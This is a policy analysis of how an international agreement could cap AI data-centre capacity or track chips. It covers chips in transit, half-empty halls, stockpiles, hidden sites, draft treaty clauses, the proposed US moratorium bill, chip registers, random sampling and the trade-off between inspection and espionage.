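In a podcast interview in late 2025, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said his problem was a shortage of finished buildings with power, and no longer of chips. As a result, he said, Microsoft could have chips in inventory that it was unable to plug in, but he did not say how many.

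The delay between sale and use gives some idea of how many chips are outside working halls. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. About 16 million of these were running if chips take three months to go from sale to operation, and about 12 million if they take six. An infrastructure count that found every working hall and estimated its contents correctly would therefore have understated the stock by 20 to 40 percent.

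Most of those chips were probably in transit. Nvidia can record a sale when a server manufacturer takes delivery, before the manufacturer has built and shipped the server. CoreWeave disclosed in May 2025 that installation took about three months after delivery, and by late 2025 it had cut this to weeks. Chips that Nvidia has made but not sold add to the stock, since the sales figures don't include them.

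The share of chips in transit is large because sales are growing fast. If an agreement stopped new production, deliveries would run out within a few months. Any chips still outside a hall after that would be a reserve rather than stock in transit, and an infrastructure count would still miss them.

### Halls waiting for chips

The opposite error comes from halls that are finished but not yet full. The best-documented Chinese case is a Huawei campus near Hohhot in Inner Mongolia. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* dates each building from satellite images and local announcements:

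| Building | Structure finished | Running | IT power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | By 24 February 2025 | By 11 June 2025 | 42 MW |
| 4 | By 24 February 2025, apart from several cooling towers | Between 5 March and 12 May 2026 | 45 MW |
| 5 | After 12 May 2026 | By 18 August 2026 | 83 MW |
| 2 | Between 7 June and 23 September 2026 | 22 December 2026 (estimate) | 46 MW |

Building 4 had its walls and roof for more than a year before it was fully in use. Counting it from February 2025 would have doubled the campus's apparent size, because Building 1 was the only other finished building. On 7 June 2026, counting Building 2 as finished would have given 133 megawatts, but only 87 were running.

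Counting cooling equipment reduces the error, since Building 4 lacked several of its cooling towers at first. But all the towers were in place by 5 March 2026, and Epoch AI still judged that the building wasn't running at full capacity. A crane stood over it, and water vapour was visible above Building 1's towers but not above Building 4's. By May some of the fans were turning and cars were parked outside. For Building 2, Epoch AI allows three months after completion for workers to install the servers.

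A working hall may also have empty racks. About 76 percent of racks in the Horinger area are reportedly occupied, and Epoch AI reduces its chip estimates accordingly. Building 6, still under construction, can reportedly support 100,000 chips, so Epoch AI expects about 76,000. An observer who assumed full racks would overestimate the number of chips by 32 percent.

Idle chips don't cause this error, because a count of installed capacity includes them. So a news report that a data centre is "underused" doesn't show that chips are missing unless it also says that racks are empty.

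If Chinese halls are partly empty, a chip shortage may be the reason, but this is hard to prove. Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* argues that the country's shortage will get worse because demand is growing much faster than Huawei's production. Builders might then finish halls before they can fill them. However, Epoch AI gives no reason for the delay at Building 4, and the missing cooling towers could explain much of it.

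If American companies are short of powered buildings while Chinese ones are short of chips, an infrastructure count would understate the American stock of chips and overstate the Chinese one. Together, these errors would make the two sides look more equal than they are. The evidence for these shortages is thin, consisting mainly of one executive's remark and one campus, but negotiators would want to settle the question before agreeing on equal ceilings.

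A government might not want to correct a rival's mistaken estimate of its chips. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, argues that China has reasons to conceal its weaknesses as well as its strengths. A state that wants to seem stronger could benefit from a half-empty hall that looks full from above.

### A stored chip and a spare missile

SALT I left spare missiles uncounted, and an infrastructure ceiling would do the same with spare chips. Chips would be easier to store than missiles. A million H100-equivalents is about 400,000 B200s, or roughly 5,600 racks of 72. Standing side by side at half a square metre each, the racks would cover about 2,800 square metres, the size of an ordinary warehouse. Stored chips need almost no electricity and give off no heat.

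Running them is another matter. The same chips would need about 830 megawatts of IT power, more than the whole of Stargate Abilene has today. How soon a state could use them depends on what it has already built:

- If a hall has empty racks, power and cooling, installation takes somewhere between a few weeks and three months. That is much slower than reloading a silo, which American legislators heard would take hours. But nearly all the work is indoors, and a satellite might see only lorries and, later, more fans turning.
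- If there is no hall, the state has to build one. Among the sites that Epoch AI had tracked by November 2025, reaching a gigawatt of total power took between one and 3.6 years from the start of construction. Observers would have many chances to see the work.

A ceiling on installed capacity partly accounts for chips stored outside data centres, because observers measure the power a hall could supply to chips, including those that would fill its empty racks. If a state fills those racks with stored chips, the capacity in use rises to the counted figure without exceeding the state's limit in megawatts. Overestimating a half-empty hall is therefore useful, since the count already allows for chips that could arrive quickly. The state could still replace older chips in a full hall with stored ones, which would raise the hall's computing capacity without changing its power.

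A stockpile of chips without halls matters most if the agreement breaks down. A state that had kept buying chips while its halls were frozen could start building halls on the day it withdrew, without having to wait for new chips. Its rival would have a year or more of warning if the state built one large site, though perhaps less if it spread the chips over many smaller buildings.

Storing chips is expensive in a way that storing missiles is not. At Epoch AI's figure of $26 billion per gigawatt for servers and networks, the hardware in the warehouse would have cost around $21 billion. The hardware would also go out of date. Epoch AI finds that the record for computing capacity at a single site doubles every seven months and the record for power every ten, which implies that computing per watt grows about 1.4-fold a year. After three years, new chips would do nearly three times as much with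 the same electricity. No company would choose to hold such a reserve for long, but a government might if it expected to lose access to new chips.

### What could be hidden on purpose

All these comparisons assume that owners aren't trying to deceive anyone. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that if a state actively conceals its facilities, outsiders can't rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents. They think hiding a site at the top of that range would be difficult, but they say they did not investigate active concealment enough and call the range of possibilities very uncertain. It is also hard to judge from public information what intelligence agencies could find by combining all their sources.

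That range is for a single site, whereas the bound of a million is for all the chips that researchers couldn't trace. The two figures are compatible, because a state could have several hidden sites, or one site and a warehouse. Even one site could matter, since 100,000 H100s could reach the highest proposed training limit in about four months. A site with that many H100s would need nearly 150 megawatts of IT power. Rubin chips equivalent to 100,000 H100s by the 8-bit measure would need about 36 megawatts at most.

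## Writing an infrastructure ceiling, and the case for tracking chips instead

The SALT I Interim Agreement had only eight short articles, and an agreement capping infrastructure could probably be about as short. But several of the new agreement's clauses would have to deal with problems that counting launchers did not raise, such as equipment already indoors and a construction boom in progress.

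### Eight clauses

With 5,000 megawatts as an example limit, the clauses might read like this:

1. Each state lists its data centre buildings and their locations, whatever work the computers inside do.
2. A building belongs on the list if it could supply more than 10 megawatts of IT power. Buildings on connected sites count as one if the same company owns or runs them.
3. The combined IT power of all listed buildings may not exceed 5,000 megawatts. The figure for each building is the lower of what its cooling equipment and its electrical supply could support.
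4. A state may finish the buildings it has under construction on the day of signature, but their full planned power counts from that day.
5. A building comes off the list once its owner has taken away the outdoor cooling equipment and the transformers, and has left the site uncovered for 60 days.
6. A state may replace the computers in a listed building. It gives 30 days' notice before adding or changing outdoor cooling or electrical equipment.
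7. Neither state interferes with the satellites and other national technical means that the other uses to check compliance, or with its purchases of commercial satellite images.
8. Neither state hides cooling or electrical equipment. If such equipment is already indoors, the owner declares its capacity and accepts a power meter on the supply cable.

Clause 1 covers every kind of computing because satellites can't reliably tell an AI hall from a cloud hall or a bitcoin mine. The 10-megawatt threshold in clause 2 comes from Koopmanschap and Barten's estimate of the smallest site satellites can find, which is probably optimistic for a search of a whole country. Counting connected sites together stops an owner from avoiding the threshold with a row of 9-megawatt buildings, but not with 9-megawatt buildings in different towns.

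Clause 4 is much stricter than the SALT I rule, which let both sides finish launchers they had started building. In late 2025 Epoch AI estimated that American AI data centres used about 5 gigawatts and would need 20 to 30 by late 2027. If two states signed an agreement during such growth and did not count unfinished buildings, they could multiply their capacity without violating it.

Clause 5 requires removal because a disconnected chiller looks much like a working one, as it did at the original Colossus. Clause 8 drops the SALT I exception for existing practices because it would exempt Amazon's standard halls and many Chinese substations.

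### A state that replaces all its chips

If the state in the earlier example, with 50 sites of 100 megawatts each, replaces all its H100s with Rubins, it at least quadruples its computing capacity by the 8-bit measure without adding any buildings or megawatts. It hides nothing, and if the old outdoor cooling equipment can handle the new racks, it doesn't have to give notice under clause 6.

The new servers and networks would cost around $130 billion at Epoch AI's prices, so the purchase would be hard to hide, but it would still be legal under all eight clauses. Negotiators could try to close the gap with a limit that falls each year, declarations of chip types, or limits on refits.

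A falling limit is the easiest of these to check from outside. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* cites a growth rate of about 1.6-fold a year in computing per watt. To cancel that out, the limit in year *t* would be:

limit = 5,000 megawatts ÷ 1.6ᵗ

The negotiators would have to set the rate in advance, and they could easily get it wrong. The table shows how much computing a state could run, as a percentage of what it had at the start, if it always filled its allowance with the newest chips.

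| Year | Limit | If computing per watt grows 1.4-fold a year | 1.6-fold | 2-fold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5,000 MW | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 3,125 MW | 88 | 100 | 125 |
| 3 | 1,221 MW | 67 | 100 | 195 |
| 5 | 477 MW | 51 | 100 | 305 |

By the fifth year, the state would have had to shut down nine-tenths of its capacity. At $12 billion per gigawatt for buildings, land and utilities, it would have abandoned about $54 billion of construction. A state that couldn't buy the newest chips would lose computing power every year, so China would have a strong reason to refuse while American export controls lasted.

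Better algorithms also weaken the limit. Scher and Thiergart cite a 2024 estimate that they cut the computing needed for a given AI capability about threefold each year. A limit meant to hold capability constant would have to fall by a factor of about 4.8 a year (1.6 × 3), from 5,000 megawatts to roughly 1,040 after the first year. Algorithmic progress affects any limit on hardware in this way, including one based on chip tracking.

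A limit based on declared chip types would be more accurate. Each state would declare which chips each building holds, and the limit would be in H100-equivalents. SALT II did something similar when it limited the warheads on each type of missile. To encourage honest declarations, the agreement could treat every building as full of the most powerful chips on sale until its owner showed otherwise. A 100-megawatt hall would then count as up to 389,000 H100-equivalents, or as 67,500 if inspectors confirmed that it held only H100s. Owners of older chips would therefore have a good reason to let inspectors in. The drawback is that inspectors would have to enter the buildings, which an infrastructure count was supposed to avoid.

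Limits on refits look weaker. If a state could replace a tenth of its H100 racks each year, half of them would hold Rubins after five years, and its computing capacity would be about 2.6 times its starting level. The limit would slow growth, but observers outside the data centres couldn't tell whether workers had replaced a tenth of the racks or all of them. They would need to know how many new chips the state had bought.

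Of the three remedies, only the falling limit avoids the need for inspectors, but it would also hurt the two sides most unequally. The other two depend on information about chips.

### A moratorium based on power and cooling

The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), which Senator Bernie Sanders introduced in March, already defines AI data centres by their power and cooling. The bill would freeze construction until Congress passes laws on AI safety, workers' share of the economic gains and the local effects of data centres. Like the SALT I rule on land-based launchers, it would stop new construction without specifying a total number.

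The bill covers any site that develops or runs AI models at scale. It also covers any site above 20 megawatts that either can deliver at least 20 kilowatts to a single rack or has liquid cooling for individual components. Ordinary racks commonly use less than 20 kilowatts and AI racks several times that, so the second test should catch AI halls whose owners deny using them for AI. The bill treats connected sites under common control as one site, much as clause 2 does.

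The moratorium would also apply to "upgrading" existing sites. The bill doesn't define the word, but its definition of a data centre includes the server racks, so replacing H100 racks with Rubin racks would probably count as upgrading. That would close the gap in the eight clauses. An American regulator could enforce it because the bill lets the energy secretary issue subpoenas and inspect sites. A foreign government could do neither, and satellites can't measure the kilowatts going to a rack.

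The bill would give foreign governments some information, though. The energy secretary would have to publish a report every quarter on each AI data centre, including its energy use and heat output. Outside analysts now estimate these figures by counting fans. The bill would also ban exports of computing hardware for AI data centres to countries without comparable laws.

None of this is in force. PBS judged the proposal unlikely to advance in either chamber (*Ocasio-Cortez and Sanders push bill to impose AI data center moratorium*). The House version went to two committees on 24 June (LegiScan, *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*, 2026). A week later, Siegel and Portuondo (2026) reported in *Data center moratorium still has few takers on Capitol Hill* that the House energy committee was about to vote on data centre legislation that did not include a moratorium.

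The bill's prospects improved somewhat in November, when the Democrats won the House and gained control of the Senate. Times Republican's *Some US House Dems urge a national moratorium* (2026) describes a press conference on 17 November where current and newly elected members called for Congress to pass the bill. But the Trump administration wants more data centres, and sponsors will have to reintroduce the bill when the new Congress meets in January.

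### How chip tracking would work

Chip tracking follows each processor from the factory to the end of its life. Scher and Thiergart describe a simple version in which inspectors visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras to make sure no one removes any. This could start immediately if governments allowed the visits.

In a more technical version, chips would report their own location by answering signals from servers around the world. The delay in each reply would show how far the chip could be from the server. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres a second, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds must be within 1,000 kilometres. That is enough to show which country a chip is in, at least away from borders, without revealing the building. The weak point is the secret key the chip uses to sign its replies, because anyone who extracted it could have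 another machine answer from the declared location.

Scher and Thiergart argued in 2024 that international agreements should focus on chips because small sites can escape detection, most data centres have nothing to do with AI, and the chip supply chain is narrow. Newer evidence has strengthened some of these reasons and weakened others.

### Small sites and large secrets

Their example of a small site was 5,000 H100s drawing about 6 megawatts, as much as roughly 5,500 American homes. They thought a state could hide such a site if it had the chips. The site might not even need grid power, since the US Navy alone has at least 100 reactors that each produce tens of megawatts or more.

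The argument is stronger now, because Rubin chips with the same 8-bit computing capacity as 5,000 H100s need less than 2 megawatts. But Rubin racks use only liquid cooling, which weakens one detail of the argument. Scher and Thiergart expected that some powerful chips would still work with air cooling, which is easier to disguise.

The best reply is that big projects are hard to keep secret. Epoch AI notes that a gigawatt data centre involves thousands of construction workers from several organisations, who are difficult to vet. About 3,000 people were working at Stargate Abilene in July 2025. Since the cooling equipment is visible too, Epoch AI thinks the popular comparison with the secret Manhattan Project is poor.

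This reply is convincing for a gigawatt in one place. It is also somewhat convincing for dispersed sites, since hiding a gigawatt would take about 170 sites of 6 megawatts, each needing electricians, deliveries and maintenance staff. But a state may not need a gigawatt. Six such sites would hold Rubin chips equivalent to 100,000 H100s, and a few electricians fitting out a medium-sized server room attract no attention. The reply therefore holds for large violations but not for the small ones that worried Scher and Thiergart.

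### Data centres that have nothing to do with AI

When Scher and Thiergart wrote, computing other than AI accounted for more than 80 percent of data centre power. They argued that a rule for all data centres above 5 megawatts would cover hundreds or thousands of sites, including some that run classified government networks. Inspectors who got in would end up looking for AI chips anyway, so they thought it would be simpler to track the chips from the start.

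AI's share of American data centre power has been growing fast. If AI's share was a fifth when it used 5 gigawatts, and other computing stayed the same, growth to between 20 and 30 gigawatts would raise that share to between 50 and 60 percent. Most of the power restricted by a ceiling on all large data centres would then be used for AI, though most of the sites might still be used for other things. Xie and colleagues could confirm AI use at only about 2 percent of the data centres on their list.

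Counting infrastructure from outside doesn't require anyone to enter classified sites, but doubtful cases would still lead to requests for access. The ceiling would also count a bank's or a hospital's servers against the same national allowance as AI chips. Chip tracking avoids that, though it would still affect the classified sites that hold AI chips.

### A narrow supply chain

Scher and Thiergart cite a figure of fewer than 20 factories that can make advanced AI chips, and one Taiwanese company now makes almost all of these chips. Watching a few factories is far easier than searching a continent for data centres. *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, describes a precedent. Under a 1987 treaty, 30 American inspectors spent 13 years beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk, checking every truck that left, and Soviet inspectors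 did the same at a plant in Utah.

Tracking would begin late, with tens of millions of H100-equivalents already sold. If the stock kept growing 2.6-fold a year, those untracked chips would make up 38 percent of the total after one year and 15 percent after two. A ceiling would stop the growth that shrinks their share, so tracking works much better if it starts a year or two before the limit does. Scher and Thiergart urged governments to begin tracking in 2025.

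Current enforcement is also weak. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, cite a case in which Singapore charged three men with fraud for allegedly misleading Dell and Supermicro about where servers with restricted Nvidia chips were going. They also cite a Reuters review of tender documents that found at least 11 Chinese organisations seeking restricted chips through cloud services. Both chip tracking and an infrastructure count would record a rented chip in the country where it stands, which may not be the country that uses it.

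Tracking is harder when a state makes its own chips. Huawei's output is still small next to Nvidia's, but no foreign supplier keeps records of it. Dodge and Hochberg cite estimates that the West's hold on the supply chain has a half-life of five to ten years. After that, tracking would depend on China letting inspectors monitor what leaves its factories, much as the Soviet Union eventually did at Votkinsk.

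Scher and Thiergart conclude that an agreement should monitor both construction and chips, with chips as the more useful target. They think monitoring data centres might be enough for domestic regulation, where the government isn't expected to hide sites. On balance, they still seem right that chips are the more useful target in an agreement between rival states. The reply about secrecy is good, but it applies to amounts of computing that a cheating state could stay well below.

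### Combining the checks

In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) break verification into separate claims that a state has to prove. Most of the difficult claims concern what the chips are computing. A state has to prove much less under a cap on computing capacity. Each state declares the chips it owns, and the other checks that there are no undeclared groups of chips with the combined power of thousands of high-end chips, even if they are scattered over many places.

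For that check they favour methods that would work however the chips were housed. Inspectors could follow random samples of chips from manufacture to destruction. Servers could have tamper-proof cases and be designed to stop working if the owner broke the rules. Governments could also rely on whistleblowers, interviews with staff and their own spies. These people-based methods could start soon, but most of the technical ones still need years of development.

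Random sampling is surprisingly powerful. If a state has secretly moved a fraction *f* of its registered chips, and inspectors ask to see *n* chosen at random, then:

chance of finding at least one missing = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If 1 percent of the chips are missing, a sample of 300 has a 95 percent chance of including at least one of them, whether the register lists one million chips or ten million. Finding a shortfall of 0.1 percent with the same confidence would take about 3,000 checks. A single mistaken assumption about chips can make a count based on electrical power wrong by 20 percent. However, sampling the register can't detect chips that were never on it, and inspectors need a serial number or some physical mark that the owner can't copy onto a cheaper chip.

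Baker and colleagues list satellite images among 15 supplementary methods, along with inspections of suspicious sites and records from the companies that supply data centres. They consider these too easy to evade if used alone, since a state could build underground or split its chips among small sites. They also think electricity is harder to use as a measure than chips, because it has many other uses and is hard to trace from the power station to the user.

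But hiding a data centre from satellites takes work that can expose the state in other ways. Their example is an underwater data centre. A satellite wouldn't see it, but only a few companies have experience of building one, and any of their employees could talk. The same applies to a large workforce on land, such as the 3,000 workers Epoch AI reports at Abilene. A ceiling on buildings would be much safer if those workers could report a violation without being punished, but a state that has decided to cheat probably wouldn't allow that.

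*Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, divides the work in a similar way. Satellites and intelligence show the broad outline of another state's investment in computing and power, and the two states have to cooperate, mainly on the chips, to establish the rest. Harack and colleagues deliberately make several worst-case assumptions, including that training across many small sites will cost almost nothing extra. Even so, they think states could verify rules on what data centres compute, but only after about five years of serious effort. A limit on the number of chips a state holds would need less verification, since nobody has to know what the chips are doing.

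### Checking a declaration against the cooling

Suppose a state declares that a building holds 280 racks of GB200 servers, or 20,160 B200 chips. With the rest of the computing equipment, each chip needs about 2.09 kilowatts:

20,160 × 2.09 kilowatts = about 42 megawatts of IT power

An analyst on the other side counts the fans and estimates a cooling capacity of 100 megawatts. Dividing by a cooling overhead of 1.1 gives 91 megawatts of IT power. With Epoch AI's error factor of 1.4, the range is 65 to 127 megawatts, well above the declared 42.

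If the errors followed a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the analyst would overestimate by this much only about once in 600 sites. In practice it would happen more often, because mistaking one kind of fan for another can produce a very large error, as it did at Microsoft's site in Wisconsin. The owner may also have installed cooling for racks that haven't arrived, or the building may contain another 49 megawatts of computers, enough for about 23,400 undeclared B200s.

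Baker and colleagues suggest responding to unclear evidence in stages. The other state would first ask the owner for an explanation, and the owner might show an order for more racks or photographs of empty floor. The state could then check whether the manufacturer's records leave 23,400 B200s unaccounted for. If doubts remained, inspectors could visit and count racks, which requires no access to the software. Demanding that the site switch off during an investigation would be a last resort.

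If the cooling estimate had been 60 megawatts, the range for IT power would be 39 to 76 megawatts, and the declaration would pass. It would also pass if the building actually held 13,200 Rubins, which draw the same 42 megawatts but have the computing capacity of about 117,000 H100s, more than twice the declared 50,000. The cooling check can show that a building has too many chips, but only a chip register recording where the state's Rubins went, or a look inside a rack, would show that it has the wrong kind.

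### Assurance and espionage

Better verification can make an agreement harder to reach. Daley begins with the nuclear test ban talks of 1963, when the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year and the United States wanted seven. No instrument could determine the right number, because it depended on how much doubt and how much spying each government would accept. The treaty they signed that year did not cover underground tests, the kind that needed inspections.

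An infrastructure ceiling would lead to the same sort of bargaining. Someone would have to decide whether an estimate 7 percent above the limit justifies an accusation, or only one 40 percent above. Daley expects opponents of any agreement to treat every imaginable way of evading it as proof that nobody can verify compliance.

He also describes a loop in which a state that fears espionage restricts the data it hands over. The other side becomes less certain, and its domestic critics demand more access, which increases the first state's fear of espionage. AI speeds up the loop because the software that spots a violation can also infer a laboratory's schedule or a country's shortages from the same data, including data collected years earlier.

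Counting from outside is less exposed to this problem, since the rival can photograph the cooling equipment with or without an agreement. The problem arises with the remedies, because declaring chip types would reveal exactly which sites have fallen behind. Baker and colleagues are not very worried about declarations of ownership, which reveal much less than declarations of use, and they note that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were.

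Daley suggests designing each check so that the inspected state can confirm what the other side has learned. This seems feasible for the power meter in clause 8. A meter that takes two readings a second could reveal when a site is training a model. A limit on capacity needs only the highest hourly reading, so the meter could store that reading alone, which would not reveal when training happens.

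### The case against counting AI at all

Dodge and Hochberg wrote their paper for the National Institute for Public Policy, an American defence research institute, and they reject the whole approach. They call it a category error to apply the "count-and-cap" logic of arms control to AI, which they regard as a general-purpose technology. The same model can write a legal brief in the morning and a phishing campaign at noon with no change that an inspector could see. States compete over chips, models, engineers and electricity, and "none of these are amenable to inspections or ceilings". (A note at the end says that Claude 4.7, an AI model, largely wrote the section containing this argument, and that the authors edited it.)

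The point about legal briefs is correct, and it would defeat a treaty that banned only military AI. It doesn't affect a limit on how much hardware a state may hold, because that limit applies whatever the hardware is used for. The claim that nobody can inspect or cap chips and electricity is too strong. Analysts using commercial images could tell that Colossus 2 was far short of a gigawatt. Dodge and Hochberg also want strict export controls that cover even chips already in circulation, and a government can't control those chips without finding them.

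Their political argument is harder to dismiss. They expect American companies to obey a treaty because courts would enforce it, while the Chinese government would make sure its own companies did not. SALT I gives this prediction mixed support. The Soviet Union dismantled old launchers late and exploited loopholes, but American intelligence never found it operating more than the limit allowed. Their other claim is that China wants limits because it is behind and would gain if the leader slowed down. But an equal ceiling in megawatts would currently favour the United States, whose chips do more with the same power.

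### Two signatories or many

Andersson Sundén and colleagues at Uppsala University examined a database of 33 arms control treaties from 1959 to 2015. It contains 10 clauses against interfering with national technical means and 7 against concealment, all of them in treaties between two states.

That is a solid precedent for an agreement between the United States and China alone. But American companies build data centres in the Gulf and elsewhere, Chinese companies rent computing power abroad, and the most important chip factories are in Taiwan. If only two states signed, either could put its extra chips in a third country that had made no promise about concealment. Andersson Sundén and colleagues say a multilateral AI treaty with a clause on concealment would be new, and they recommend one.

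More signatories would also change who does the inspecting. In the same database, the parties to bilateral treaties inspect each other in 95 percent of cases, while multilateral treaties use an institution's inspectors about half the time. Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose a new international body that would continuously monitor electricity grids and chip exports. An unusual reading would automatically trigger an inspection, because in the past states have rarely demanded one when the suspect had a powerful ally.
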